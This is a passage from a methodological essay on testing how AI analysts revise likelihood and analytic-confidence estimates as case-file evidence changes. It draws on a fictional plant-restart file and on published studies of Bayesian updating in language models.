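Tversky's earlier report, also called *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), included a draft of the study. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that landed on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw samples of 3 to 33 spins and estimated the probability that the coin favored heads. The odds that it did start out even. Each head multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. So *h* heads and *t* tails give odds of 1.5^(*h* − *t*), which depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails.

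Five heads in 5 spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both give five more heads than tails, and both justify a probability of 88%. The students' median answer was 92.5% for the small sample and 60% for the large one. In a regression where the proportion of heads and the sample size should have counted equally, the proportion counted nearly six times as much.

Another experiment in the draft showed how easily people overlook the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the alternative hypothesis is true. Fifty students saw 7 heads in 12 spins of a coin that might be biased to land heads 60% of the time. If the only alternative was a fair coin, the correct probability that the coin had this bias was 54%, and the students' median answer was 55%. If the alternative was a coin that landed heads 25% of the time, the correct probability was 95%, but their median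 answer rose only to 65%.

In the Tarsk file, the report's content determines the strength of the evidence, and the official's record determines its weight. An AI analyst with the human bias would overreact to a dramatic report from the poor source and underreact to a lukewarm one from the good source. This is a reason to use a factorial design that varies both the record and the wording, which could change from "has orders to restart the line" to "has heard talk of restarting the line".

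### A separate rule for analytic confidence

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this example to separate what a belief predicts from how much evidence supports it. For someone who began with no view about the coin, one more head raises the estimate to 60% after two tosses but only to 51% after forty. The likelihood is the same before that extra toss, but the estimate with forty tosses behind it deserves much more confidence. (Language models often lose track of this: in the nine that Li and colleagues tested, 64 observations counted for as few as 9 or as many as 151.)

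Likelihood and the weight of the evidence usually rise together. *Application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* compares them to a person's height and weight, which correlate but measure different things. A tester who treats them as one quantity will usually be right but will go wrong when strong evidence points against the claim.

Suppose the tester adds recent photographs from inside the Tarsk plant, showing that all the presses are gone. The likelihood of a restart should fall from 63% to perhaps 3%, but analytic confidence should rise, because the judgment no longer depends on one person's word. A tester who expected both to fall would mark a sound analyst as wrong and reward one that wrote "low confidence" only because the probability was low.

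In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. They presented 223 national security professionals with decisions such as a hostage rescue and varied each part separately from the probability. All three parts affected how the professionals judged the decisions.

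These parts can conflict. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, but another month of study would probably not change it much. The tester must therefore tell the AI analyst which meaning of "confidence" to use. Reliability of the evidence seems the best choice, since the agencies in the National Intelligence University's survey all put sourcing first. The expected changes to the good-source version are then as follows.

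| Change | Likelihood of a restart | Analytic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The official's record becomes poor | falls | falls |
| An independent source supports the official | rises | rises |
| The rail manager repeats the official's account | stays the same | stays the same |
| Photographs show that the presses are gone | falls | rises |
| An equally good source contradicts the official | falls | depends on the definition |

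In the last case, likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out and the probability returns to 30%. The analyst now has more evidence, but it conflicts, so either more or less confidence seems defensible. It is probably best not to grade the confidence level there. The number of sources is also an unreliable guide, because a single decisive source can be enough for a sound judgment, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out.

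As CIA director in 2007, Michael Hayden came close to combining near-certainty with low confidence, which the university's researchers called nonsensical. He told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was "of course" part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because analysts could not find the program's other parts. The combination makes sense if the certainty comes from prior assumptions, but it is a mistake if the certainty came from a report that the tester has since weakened.

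Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that a statement of confidence is most useful when it describes how much an estimate might shift with new information. A tester can check whether the AI analyst's confidence levels do this by taking two versions of a file that lead to similar likelihoods but different confidence levels, and adding the same contrary report to both. The low-confidence estimate should move further.

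### When the likelihood ratios are unknown

Real case files almost never include figures like 80% and 20%, and the Tarsk file doesn't quite supply them. A common correction for small samples adds one success and one failure to a record, so the official's seven correct reports out of eight become eight out of ten, or 80%. That is the share of the official's reports that proved correct, but the likelihood ratio depends on how often the official would report a restart that isn't coming. That rate is 20% only if the official is equally accurate about plants that restart and plants that stay closed. The official also reports an order, which the plant may not carry out. For the poor source, the same correction turns four correct reports out of eight into five out of ten, or 50%. That source's report would then provide no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 30% instead of rising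 to 34%.

Asking the AI analyst for the likelihood ratio has so far given discouraging results. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of the ratios from GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of those from Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means that the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false, so any prior above zero leads to certainty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for the logarithm of the ratio produced inflated values, often with the wrong sign. It worked better to have the model score, from 0 to 10, how typical the evidence would be under each outcome, but these scores are only a substitute for probabilities.

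### Direction and order

A tester without trustworthy ratios can use a weaker standard, under which confidence only has to move in the right direction and stronger evidence has to move it further. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, set this out as inequalities. Supporting evidence should raise the probability of a claim, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The stronger of two supporting pieces of evidence should also produce the higher probability. For Tarsk, this means:

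background only ≤ poor source < good source = shared origin < independent sources

The equals sign is the hardest part to test. The tester should decide in advance how large a difference to tolerate, perhaps using the placebo results, and run enough copies to show that the actual difference is smaller. Both models and people can fail this part. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o irrelevant passages with science questions, its average confidence in its answers fell from 0.93 to 0.86. In Tversky's draft, students knew that a coin had a 90% chance of favoring heads, then saw five heads in ten spins. That result should not have changed the probability, but their median estimate was 60%.

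The standard's main weakness is that it ignores the size of a shift. An analyst that answered 48%, 50%, 50% and 52% for the four basic versions would get the order right, but it would call all of them a "roughly even chance", so its readers would learn nothing from a second source. Another that answered 35%, 97%, 97% and 99% would also pass.

Researchers have found errors of both kinds. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, not trained as chatbots. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the evidence to calculate the expected shifts in its confidence. Depending on the model, 64% to 76% of the shifts went in the right direction, but the slope of actual against expected shifts was only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be correct.

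Igoe and colleagues found the opposite error. The models they tested read up to 16 experimental results about a biological hypothesis and stated its probability as the results accumulated. The researchers knew whether a direct experiment supported each hypothesis, so they could compare the shifts with the outcomes without assuming any ratios. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results, lowered it after refuting ones and changed it only slightly after inconclusive ones, as the weaker standard requires. But the shifts were too large. When Qwen3, an open model, answered without reasoning first, its shifts were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less, and the shifts of a Qwen3 version that the researchers had trained on such questions were close to the correct size.

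These results may not conflict, since Imran and colleagues used smaller models and measured belief from the probabilities the models gave to words, not from stated numbers. But they mean a tester cannot assume which way an AI analyst will err.

The size of the error can also depend on whether the news is good or bad. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that stronger evidence moved estimates of a patient's risk further in both directions, as it should, but that signs of deterioration moved them further than matched signs of improvement. When the evidence was strong, deterioration had the larger effect in 67% of comparisons and improvement in 27%, even after adjusting for how much room each estimate had to move. An AI analyst with a similar tendency would overreact to signs of a threat. A tester could check for this at Tarsk by adding an equally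 reliable report that the plant will stay closed. This should lower a prior of 30% to 10%, which is as large a shift in log odds as the rise to 63%.

### Disagreements about priors and grades

One objection to any such standard is that analysts can reasonably start from different priors and disagree about what a source grade is worth. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. A tester who accepted only one answer would have had to fail at least one of them. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that Morell told President Obama that counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own work on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

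Differences in priors change the estimates for Tarsk considerably, but they do not change the order:

| Prior | Poor source | Good source, or shared origin | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 87% |
| 60% | 65% | 86% | 96% |

Unless the prior is 0 or 1, a higher likelihood ratio gives a higher probability. The tester can also find the analyst's own prior by replacing the official's report with an irrelevant one, and then measure the shift from that prior.

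Analysts who disagree about how reliable each grade is often also agree on which sources should move confidence more. Suppose a B source supports a claim with a prior of 30%. An analyst who thinks B sources are right 70% of the time should move to 50%, and one who thinks they are right 90% of the time should move to 79%. Both should move less for a D source, as long as they agree that B is better than D.

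The order becomes debatable when two versions differ in more than one way. If D sources are right 55% of the time, two independent ones justify an estimate of 39%, well below the 63% for one good source. If they are right 70% of the time, two justify an estimate of 70%, which is above the 63%. It is safer to grade only pairs in which one version is better in a single respect and equal in all others.

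Suspicion of deception can reverse even a simple comparison. If an analyst believes that the poor source spreads false stories on purpose and is right only 30% of the time, the source's report should lower the analyst's estimate from 30% to 16%. The tester can prevent this suspicion by stating in the file that the official's past errors were honest mistakes.

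## Changing the strength and amount of evidence

The simplest edits to a case file leave the sources alone and change what they report. In the Tarsk file, they might look like this:

| Feature | Weaker evidence for a restart | Stronger evidence for a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Photographs show coal trucks at the gate on one day | Photographs show coal trucks at the gate on six days |
| Identification | The official reports that "a shell plant in the north" has the order | The official reports that Tarsk has the order |
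| Relevance | The ministry has bought steel for bridges | The ministry has bought steel for shell casings |
| Contradiction | A guard reports that workers are dismantling the presses | A guard reports that workers are complaining about their pay |

In the first three rows, the stronger version should raise both the likelihood of a restart and the analytic confidence. The claim about the presses should lower the likelihood, but its effect on confidence depends on how confidence is defined, as with any contradictory report.

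### Early results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Kim and colleagues tried most of these changes in their 2025 conference paper. They tested their four rules for the direction and order of shifts: confirmation, disconfirmation, irrelevance and evidence power. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date, so the results are weak evidence about a current AI analyst, but the experiment's design is still useful to learn from.

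The questions came from SciQ (school science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Each had a passage supporting the right answer, which the researchers shortened, contradicted or swapped for another. The model then answered and stated how confident it was. These are GPT-4o's averages on 200 questions from each of two datasets:

| Evidence in the prompt | Science: confidence | Science: correct | Arithmetic: confidence | Arithmetic: correct |
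|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 73% | 92% | 24% |
| Full passage | 99% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| About half its sentences | 95% | 82% | 96% | 77% |
| Full passage plus contrary sentences | 98% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Contrary sentences only | 88% | 68% | 88% | 17% |
| Passage from another question | 86% | 70% | 89% | 20% |

The full passage raised stated confidence for both models on all three datasets, so confirmation held. The size of the increases is much less impressive. On the arithmetic problems, the passage raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 73 points but its confidence by only 7, because the model was already 92% confident without any evidence.

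Removing half the passage also lowered accuracy much more than confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy in arithmetic fell by 20 points and its confidence by 3. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 95% to 67%, while its confidence fell only from nearly 100% to 96%. An AI analyst that behaved this way would be almost as confident with half a report missing, even though its caveats should mention such a gap.

Contrary sentences had almost no effect when the full passage was also present, even when there were as many contrary sentences as genuine ones. That may be reasonable for school science, where a model can use prior knowledge of what mitochondria do to reject a false sentence about them. But nobody has prior knowledge of Tarsk, so the analyst can't use it to decide whether the official or the guard is right.

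When GPT-3.5-turbo was given only contrary sentences about an arithmetic problem, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It is unclear whether this violates the disconfirmation assumption, because the model rated its confidence in whatever answer it gave. If the contrary sentences led it to change its answer, it may have been following the evidence. A test of an AI analyst avoids this ambiguity by asking for the probability of one fixed claim, such as a restart within six months.

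Irrelevant passages generally lowered accuracy as well as confidence. On the science questions, both fell 14 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, so its lower confidence was in a sense justified. Passages from an entirely different dataset affected the models less than passages on a related subject. This suggests that, for Tarsk, a report about another closed factory would be a tougher placebo than one about road repairs. It would also be harder to make that report uninformative about Tarsk, as a placebo must be.

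To test evidence power, Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that supported the same answer, one more strongly than the other. For example, one passage was detailed and the other general, or one described a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation. Stated confidence was higher for the stronger passage (p = 0.015), but the probabilities that the models assigned to their answer tokens weren't reliably higher. Accuracy sometimes fell with the more detailed passage. The extra detail may have made the answer harder to find while making the passage look more convincing.

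### Medical, scientific and forecasting evidence

Tests from 2026 use newer models and often more realistic material. The clearest response to the strength of evidence comes from *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, which used intensive-care records. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers kept the rest of the prompt fixed and added breathing measurements that were better or worse by a small, moderate or large amount.

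| Strength of the new evidence | Worse measurements | Better measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

The size of the shift grew with the strength of the evidence in over 97% of cases, in both directions. Neutral information never changed the estimate, and repeated information changed it in only 3% of cases. These last two results are much better than GPT-4o's response to irrelevant passages, but the prompt also contained the model's previous estimate, which the model could simply have copied.

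The model's estimates were still nearly useless as predictions. Given one patient who later needed a ventilator and one who didn't, it would have ranked them correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An analyst can respond to evidence in an orderly way and still predict poorly.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that adding a single sentence of evidence usually moves models' judgments about everyday scenes in the right direction. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. In each of the 15 combinations of model and settings, the added sentences shifted the stated probability the right way on average, by 16 to 29 points. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it can't be used to judge whether the shifts were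 the right size.

Jhang also describes EvolveCast, a 2025 test that is closer to intelligence work, in which models forecast real events before and after reading a news item. The researchers compared the models' revisions with those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus and concluded that the models revised too little. However, a news item can contain several developments that support different forecasts, and the human forecasters could have been wrong.

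Missing evidence has a smaller effect on stated confidence than it should. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) withheld some of the physical examination, scans and laboratory results from medical cases. They also used questions that require three linked facts and supplied none, some or all of the three supporting paragraphs. They filled the gaps with related but unhelpful paragraphs so that a model couldn't judge from the length of the text how complete the evidence was. A tester could do the same when removing reports from a case file.

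The researchers estimated how far confidence should move by having the model answer each version repeatedly and counting how often it was right, so they didn't need to assume any likelihood ratios. If removing the scans cuts this success rate from 80% to 50%, confidence should also fall by 30 points. For Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, two recent open models, changes in stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.41 with changes in the success rate. Fine-tuning on such versions made confidence follow the evidence more closely.

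Their mathematics also gives a way to score a whole set of versions. The average squared error of a model's confidence is the sum of two parts: the error in its average confidence on each problem, and the error in how its confidence changes between versions. Only the second part shows whether confidence follows the evidence. To calculate it for one problem, a tester takes the difference between the actual and expected shift for every pair of versions, squares it, averages the results and halves the average.

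Stated confidence may also depend on whether information is missing or contradictory. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small, now old model, choose between Alzheimer-type disease and depression for 45 invented patients. When the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer's, the model's average confidence was 85% if the description was clear, 73% if some signs pointed to depression, and 69% if important information was missing. Confidence fell as it should, but the model was correct only 44% of the time when the signs conflicted. That 44% is very rough because it comes from three patients and three wordings of the prompt. Average confidence was also 85% when the evidence for Alzheimer's was strong and clear, no higher than when it was moderate and clear.

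More material can make a model less uncertain even when the material is bad. According to *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), adding evidence to medical questions almost eliminated the answer "uncertain", even when the evidence was about dangerous or absurd treatments. An AI analyst with this tendency would drop its caveats because the file contained material on the subject, even if that material was poor.

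In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), two forecasting agents grew more confident as they did research, on all three sets of questions. Their forecasts generally improved too, but not always when their confidence rose. One agent gave a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 in a certain week because it had found a reported high of $189.33. When it read the question's timing requirements more closely, it lowered the estimate to 58% and eventually to 45%. The agents chose their own documents, so this wasn't a controlled test of the quantity of evidence. But because the agent's largest revision came from rereading, the example does show why a count such as "six documents" isn't a good measure of that quantity.

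Igoe and colleagues used experts' judgments to grade biological results by their relevance to a hypothesis. The models they had not trained for the task gave too much weight to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant. All the models gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work in the same way. An intelligence analyst might similarly give more weight to a national survey of arms production than to a delivery note from a plant's usual supplier.

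Contradictory results together also had effects that one couldn't predict from the effect of each alone. If a supporting result and a matching refuting one are independent, their combined effect on the log odds should be the sum of their separate effects. For Qwen3 answering without reasoning, the combined effect differed from that sum by the equivalent of a nearly sixfold change in the odds. So a tester who has measured an analyst's response to the official's report and to the guard's still needs to test a version that contains both.

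A false passage can mislead a model without lowering its confidence. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three small open models questions with no passage, a correct passage or a plausible false one. The false passages often turned right answers into wrong ones, and the models' token probabilities showed little uncertainty. One model, given a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, named him as president. In a fictional case file, however, the analyst is supposed to believe the file. If the analyst should doubt a false report, the tester has to put a reason for doubt in the file.

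### How many observations an estimate is worth

The coin experiments by Li and colleagues isolate the amount of evidence. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every possible chance is equally plausible at first. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, an ideal reasoner puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The researchers gave the models the same tosses in two forms, a record of every outcome in order and a summary of only the number of heads and tails. The ideal reasoner reaches the same probability from either form.

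To find out how much evidence a model treats its estimate as having, they added new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. They fitted this equation to the results:

new estimate = *c* + *a* × (share of heads in the old tosses) + *S* × (share of heads in the new tosses)

Here *c* is a constant, *a* measures how much the old tosses still affect the estimate, and *S* measures how much the new ones do. The weight of the old evidence is then

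*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

where *m* is the number of new tosses. Suppose there are 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. For an ideal reasoner, *a* is 64/82, or about 0.78, and *S* is 16/82, or about 0.195, so *w* is 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64. The old evidence is worth the 64 tosses it consists of. A model with an *a* of 0.6 and an *S* of 0.35 would treat the same evidence as worth only about 27 tosses, and would give up its estimate too easily.

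Li and colleagues measured *w* in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. They used two questions that should have the same answer: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and how probable heads is on the next toss. Across the nine models, 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. These are the results for four of the models:

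| Model | 100 tosses: record | 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal reasoner | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

No simple correction would fix these errors. When given a summary, Qwen3.8-27B changed its answer too little and Qwen3.5-397B changed its answer too much. Changing the question roughly tripled the weight Qwen3.5-397B gave the summary. The largest models' answers were no closer to 64 on average than the smallest models' answers.

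A direct comparison shows the same thing without the equation. The researchers took records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own computers, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimates moved by the same amount in both cases, but the table shows that it responded to records and summaries very differently under the other question.

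Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three of the models wrote out the number of heads and tails, added the new tosses and calculated an answer from the total. They then treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given a record or a summary. When the same models answered directly, they treated a record as worth 17 to 30 tosses and a summary as worth 16 to 107.

The answers depended on what the models had written, including their mistakes. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, a miscount changed what the correct result would be, and 179 of those answers gave the result for the miscounted number. Counting also made responses long. The median response to a record was between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, depending on the model.

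Li and colleagues think that the models estimate the weight of the evidence afresh from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a tally. In one of two further experiments that support this, they blocked Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 of 64 tosses, although it had already processed the later tosses with the earlier ones in view. The record's effect on its prediction fell to 34% of what it had been, and the record's weight fell to 29%.

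They also altered the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) of two small models so that the models made the prediction a different record would have caused. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this artificial effect, while a passage about a library left it in place. But in Qwen3.8-27B the artificial effect lasted at least as long as a real record's effect, so the explanation may not apply to every kind of model.

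Leading commercial models did better, though the researchers could test them only through their replies. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol treated the record as worth 67 to 72 tosses and the summary as worth 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon, also with reasoning off, treated both as worth 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, treated both as worth 66.

### Testing with a later report

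An AI analyst can therefore state the same likelihood for two case files but revise it differently after the next report. A tester who looks only at the first assessment will miss this, so a thorough test also adds the same new evidence to both files and compares the revisions.

Evidence about rates is the easiest to start with, because the coin formula applies almost directly. Suppose the Tarsk file describes other closed plants where crews cleared the access road. In one version of the file, 2 out of 4 later restarted, and in the other, 20 out of 40 did. If the analyst knows nothing else, the right estimate is 50% in both. The tester then adds three more plants, none of which restarted. The estimate should fall to 3/9, or 33%, in the first version and only to 21/45, or 47%, in the second. An analyst that answers 40% both times has ignored the sample sizes.

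Most intelligence reports are unlike coin tosses, so choosing the new report takes care. For example, two versions of the Tarsk file both justify raising an estimate from a prior of 30% to 63%. In the first, the official's report alone quadruples the odds. In the second, the official is less reliable, so that report only doubles the odds, and a report from an independent rail manager doubles them again.

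Adding a contrary report from a new source won't separate the two versions. By Bayes' rule, an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should bring both estimates back to 30%, however many sources support them. Coin tosses are different because the old and new tosses all provide information about the same unknown quantity, the coin's bias.

The new report should undermine part of the existing support instead. If the tester adds proof that the official never saw the order and guessed, the official's report becomes worthless. The estimates should then change as follows:

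| Version | Before | After the official's report collapses |
|---|---|---|
| The official alone | 63% | 30% |
| The official and an independent rail manager | 63% | 46% |

On the logarithmic scale, the first shift should be twice as large as the second. This comparison also tests the analyst's confidence levels. If the analyst reports "low confidence" for the first version and "moderate confidence" for the second, but both estimates fall by the same amount, the confidence levels are misleading.

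The AI analyst should also write the later report in a fresh run, where it can't see the earlier assessment. In the intensive-care study, the researchers kept a patient's current measurements fixed and changed only the previous risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points.

The new report also has to take the same form in both versions. In several of the models Li and colleagues tested, 16 new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave only the totals. For three models, they also measured the probability of heads as the next item in the sequence. New tosses had little or no effect on this probability when they continued the line of the old record, but a much larger effect when they were on a separate line. A tester could easily produce a similar difference by accident, for example by adding a separate report to one case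 file and an extra sentence to the other.

The numbers themselves don't apply to written assessments. One toss is as informative as another, but a single photograph of an empty hall may be stronger evidence than ten rumors, and no formula gives the correct weight of a typical file. Reasoning may not work as well on written assessments either, because the models succeeded by counting tosses. An informant's report is more like a source's claim about the coin's bias than a list of tosses. When the prompt contained such a claim instead, there was nothing to count, and the reasoning followed different rules. After seeing new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B ignored the claim in 54% of its responses. Qwen3-32B did so in 26%, and more often calculated how likely the source was to be right.

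The effect of form probably carries over, and it matters most for an AI analyst that condenses reports into notes before it writes. The notes may keep the likelihood but omit the amount of evidence behind it. Recording that amount helps only if the model uses it, as the results for summaries show. The tester should run the whole system, including the step that condenses the reports, and add the later report after that step. If the estimate moves much further than it does when the same model has the full reports, the notes have made the amount of evidence seem smaller than it was.

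## Changing the reliability of the source

A tester can also change a report's source while keeping its wording the same, as in the poor-source version of the Tarsk file. The assessment should then give a lower likelihood, state lower analytic confidence, and include a caveat about the official's record.

That version lowers both the official's grade and track record. The two edits reinforce each other, which suits a first test but doesn't show which one the analyst used. To find out, the tester runs some versions with only a grade and others with only a record. Keeping both and changing just one wouldn't work, because it would create a contradiction, such as a "usually reliable" official who was wrong half the time.

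### Grades, track records and descriptions

A case file can convey a source's reliability in three forms:

| Form | More reliable source | Less reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Source grade: B | Source grade: D |
| Track record | 7 of the source's 8 earlier reports proved correct | 4 of the source's 8 earlier reports proved correct |
| Description | A deputy minister who attends the production meetings | A driver who waits outside the production meetings |

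A source's letter grade for reliability is the easiest cue to edit, but the analyst has to know what the letters mean. The tester can run the same pair of versions with and without a key to the grades. If confidence shifts only when the key is included, the analyst either doesn't know the grading system or doesn't apply it unprompted.

F is probably the most revealing letter. It means that nobody can yet judge the source, but an analyst that reads the letters as school marks will treat it as the worst rating. Suppose half of all untested officials are as good as the Tarsk official with the good record, and half are as bad as the one with the poor record. An untested official would then report a restart in 67.5% of the cases where one was coming and in 32.5% of the cases where none was. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, which raises the estimate from 30% to 47%, between the 34% for the poor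 source and the 63% for the good one. A report from a source rated E should leave the estimate near 30% or even lower it.

The tester can turn a source's track record into a rough likelihood ratio, which a description doesn't allow. Descriptions are closest to what Directive 203 requires, but changing one tends to change several things at once. For example, a deputy minister has better access than a driver but may also have more reason to mislead, and a language model's training data includes a great deal about both kinds of people.

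Changing the number in an Admiralty grade changes how well other information appears to support the report, as well as its apparent reliability. A change from B2 to B1 implies that another source has confirmed the report, and if that source's report is also in the file, the analyst may count it twice. A change from B2 to B5 implies that other information contradicts the report, but an analyst that looks for the contradiction in the Tarsk file won't find it.

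Some AI analysts will normally receive both the letter and the number, so the test has to include a number. A 2 suits both one-source versions of the file, because it means the report fits the other information but is unconfirmed. The tester can then change B2 to D2. Graders mostly pick matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, so D2 may look odd to someone who knows their habits, but it doesn't contradict anything in the file. A 2 would be wrong for the version with two independent sources, because the second source confirms the report.

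### Swapping two sources' track records

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of track records. In each scenario, two observers give different answers to a small factual question, such as whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In one version, the observer who says the upper cabinet was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other observer in four of eight. The matched version swaps these records but keeps the reports, their timing and the quality of the evidence behind them the same.

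The model reads the whole case in a fresh context, picks the location that the evidence supports better, and replies with a single letter. If A and B are the two answers, the effect of the records is:

effect = share of B choices when B's source has the better record − share of B choices when A's source has it

An effect of 0 means that the swap made no difference overall, and an effect of 100 points means that every choice followed the better record. In separate requests, the researchers asked which source had been right more often. These are the results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

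| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 point |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All eight models could tell which source was better, so the differences in the last column can't come from a failure to read the records. Zhang and colleagues checked this by counting only the scenarios in which a model had identified the better source in both versions. The effects hardly changed, staying at 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4.

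Despite these weak effects, the models did respond to other evidence. Given a trusted record that settled the dispute, all eight models chose the right answer at least 96% of the time. GPT-5.4, which barely reacted to the sources' records, reacted strongly to whether reports had independent origins.

Part of the gap between models may come from how the researchers ran them. The Qwen models answered with reasoning switched off, while the commercial models used their providers' own settings. Reasoning greatly changed how models weighed coin tosses, and it might do the same for track records. However, a difference in reasoning settings can't easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol. A different prompt also changed how much some of the Qwen models used the records.

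Ranking two sources is also easier than knowing their records. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the better source, but it got both counts exactly right only 36% of the time. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, it recognized in 0.3% of cases that they were equal. GPT-5.4 did so in 4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol did so in at least 99%. A tester who asks the AI analyst about its sources should therefore include a pair with equal records, because some models will name a better source even when there isn't one.

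In the Tarsk file, no second source disputes the official's account, so the file is closer to another of the researchers' comparisons. They gave both sources the same record and raised it from four correct reports to seven. This moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, Grok 4.3's by 49, Claude Opus 4.7's by 24 and GPT-5.4's by 11. The Qwen models' choices moved by 7 points or less, in the opposite direction. Most of the models that used the records to compare two sources also used them when both sources had the same record, but less.

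For some models, the size of the effect depended on the subject of the dispute. Swapping the records moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 52 points in scenarios about where something was and by 21 points in scenarios about which version of something was current. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 100 points in each of the 12 kinds of scenario. With a model like Claude Opus 4.7, a tester with only one case file could easily measure an effect half or twice the average.

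### A choice is not a confidence level

Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for a likelihood, a level of analytic confidence or a caveat, so their results can't show how much any of these would change.

A forced choice changes only when the model's estimate crosses the halfway point. If swapping the records lowered a model's estimate for the upper cabinet from 51% to 49%, its choice would reverse even though its confidence had hardly changed. If another model's estimate fell from 95% to 60%, its choice would stay the same. GPT-6 Sol might therefore respond far too little in a written assessment, and Qwen3.8-27B might respond to some extent. The zero for Qwen3.8-27B is still a bad sign, because across 300 scenarios at least a few estimates should lie near the halfway point.

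The same design works with stated likelihoods. Suppose the Tarsk official reports that the plant will restart and a guard reports that it will stay closed. With the small-sample correction, a record of seven out of eight gives a likelihood ratio of 4 and a record of four out of eight gives a ratio of 1. If the prior is 30%, the estimates should be:

| Official's record | Guard's record | Likelihood of a restart |
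|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 63% |
| 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 10% |

An analyst whose estimate fell from 63% to 55% would have captured only 8 points of this 53-point difference, and its answer to a forced choice would have stayed the same because both estimates are above 50%. An analyst whose estimate fell from 52% to 48% would have captured only 4 points, but its answer would have reversed.

### Dates and changing records

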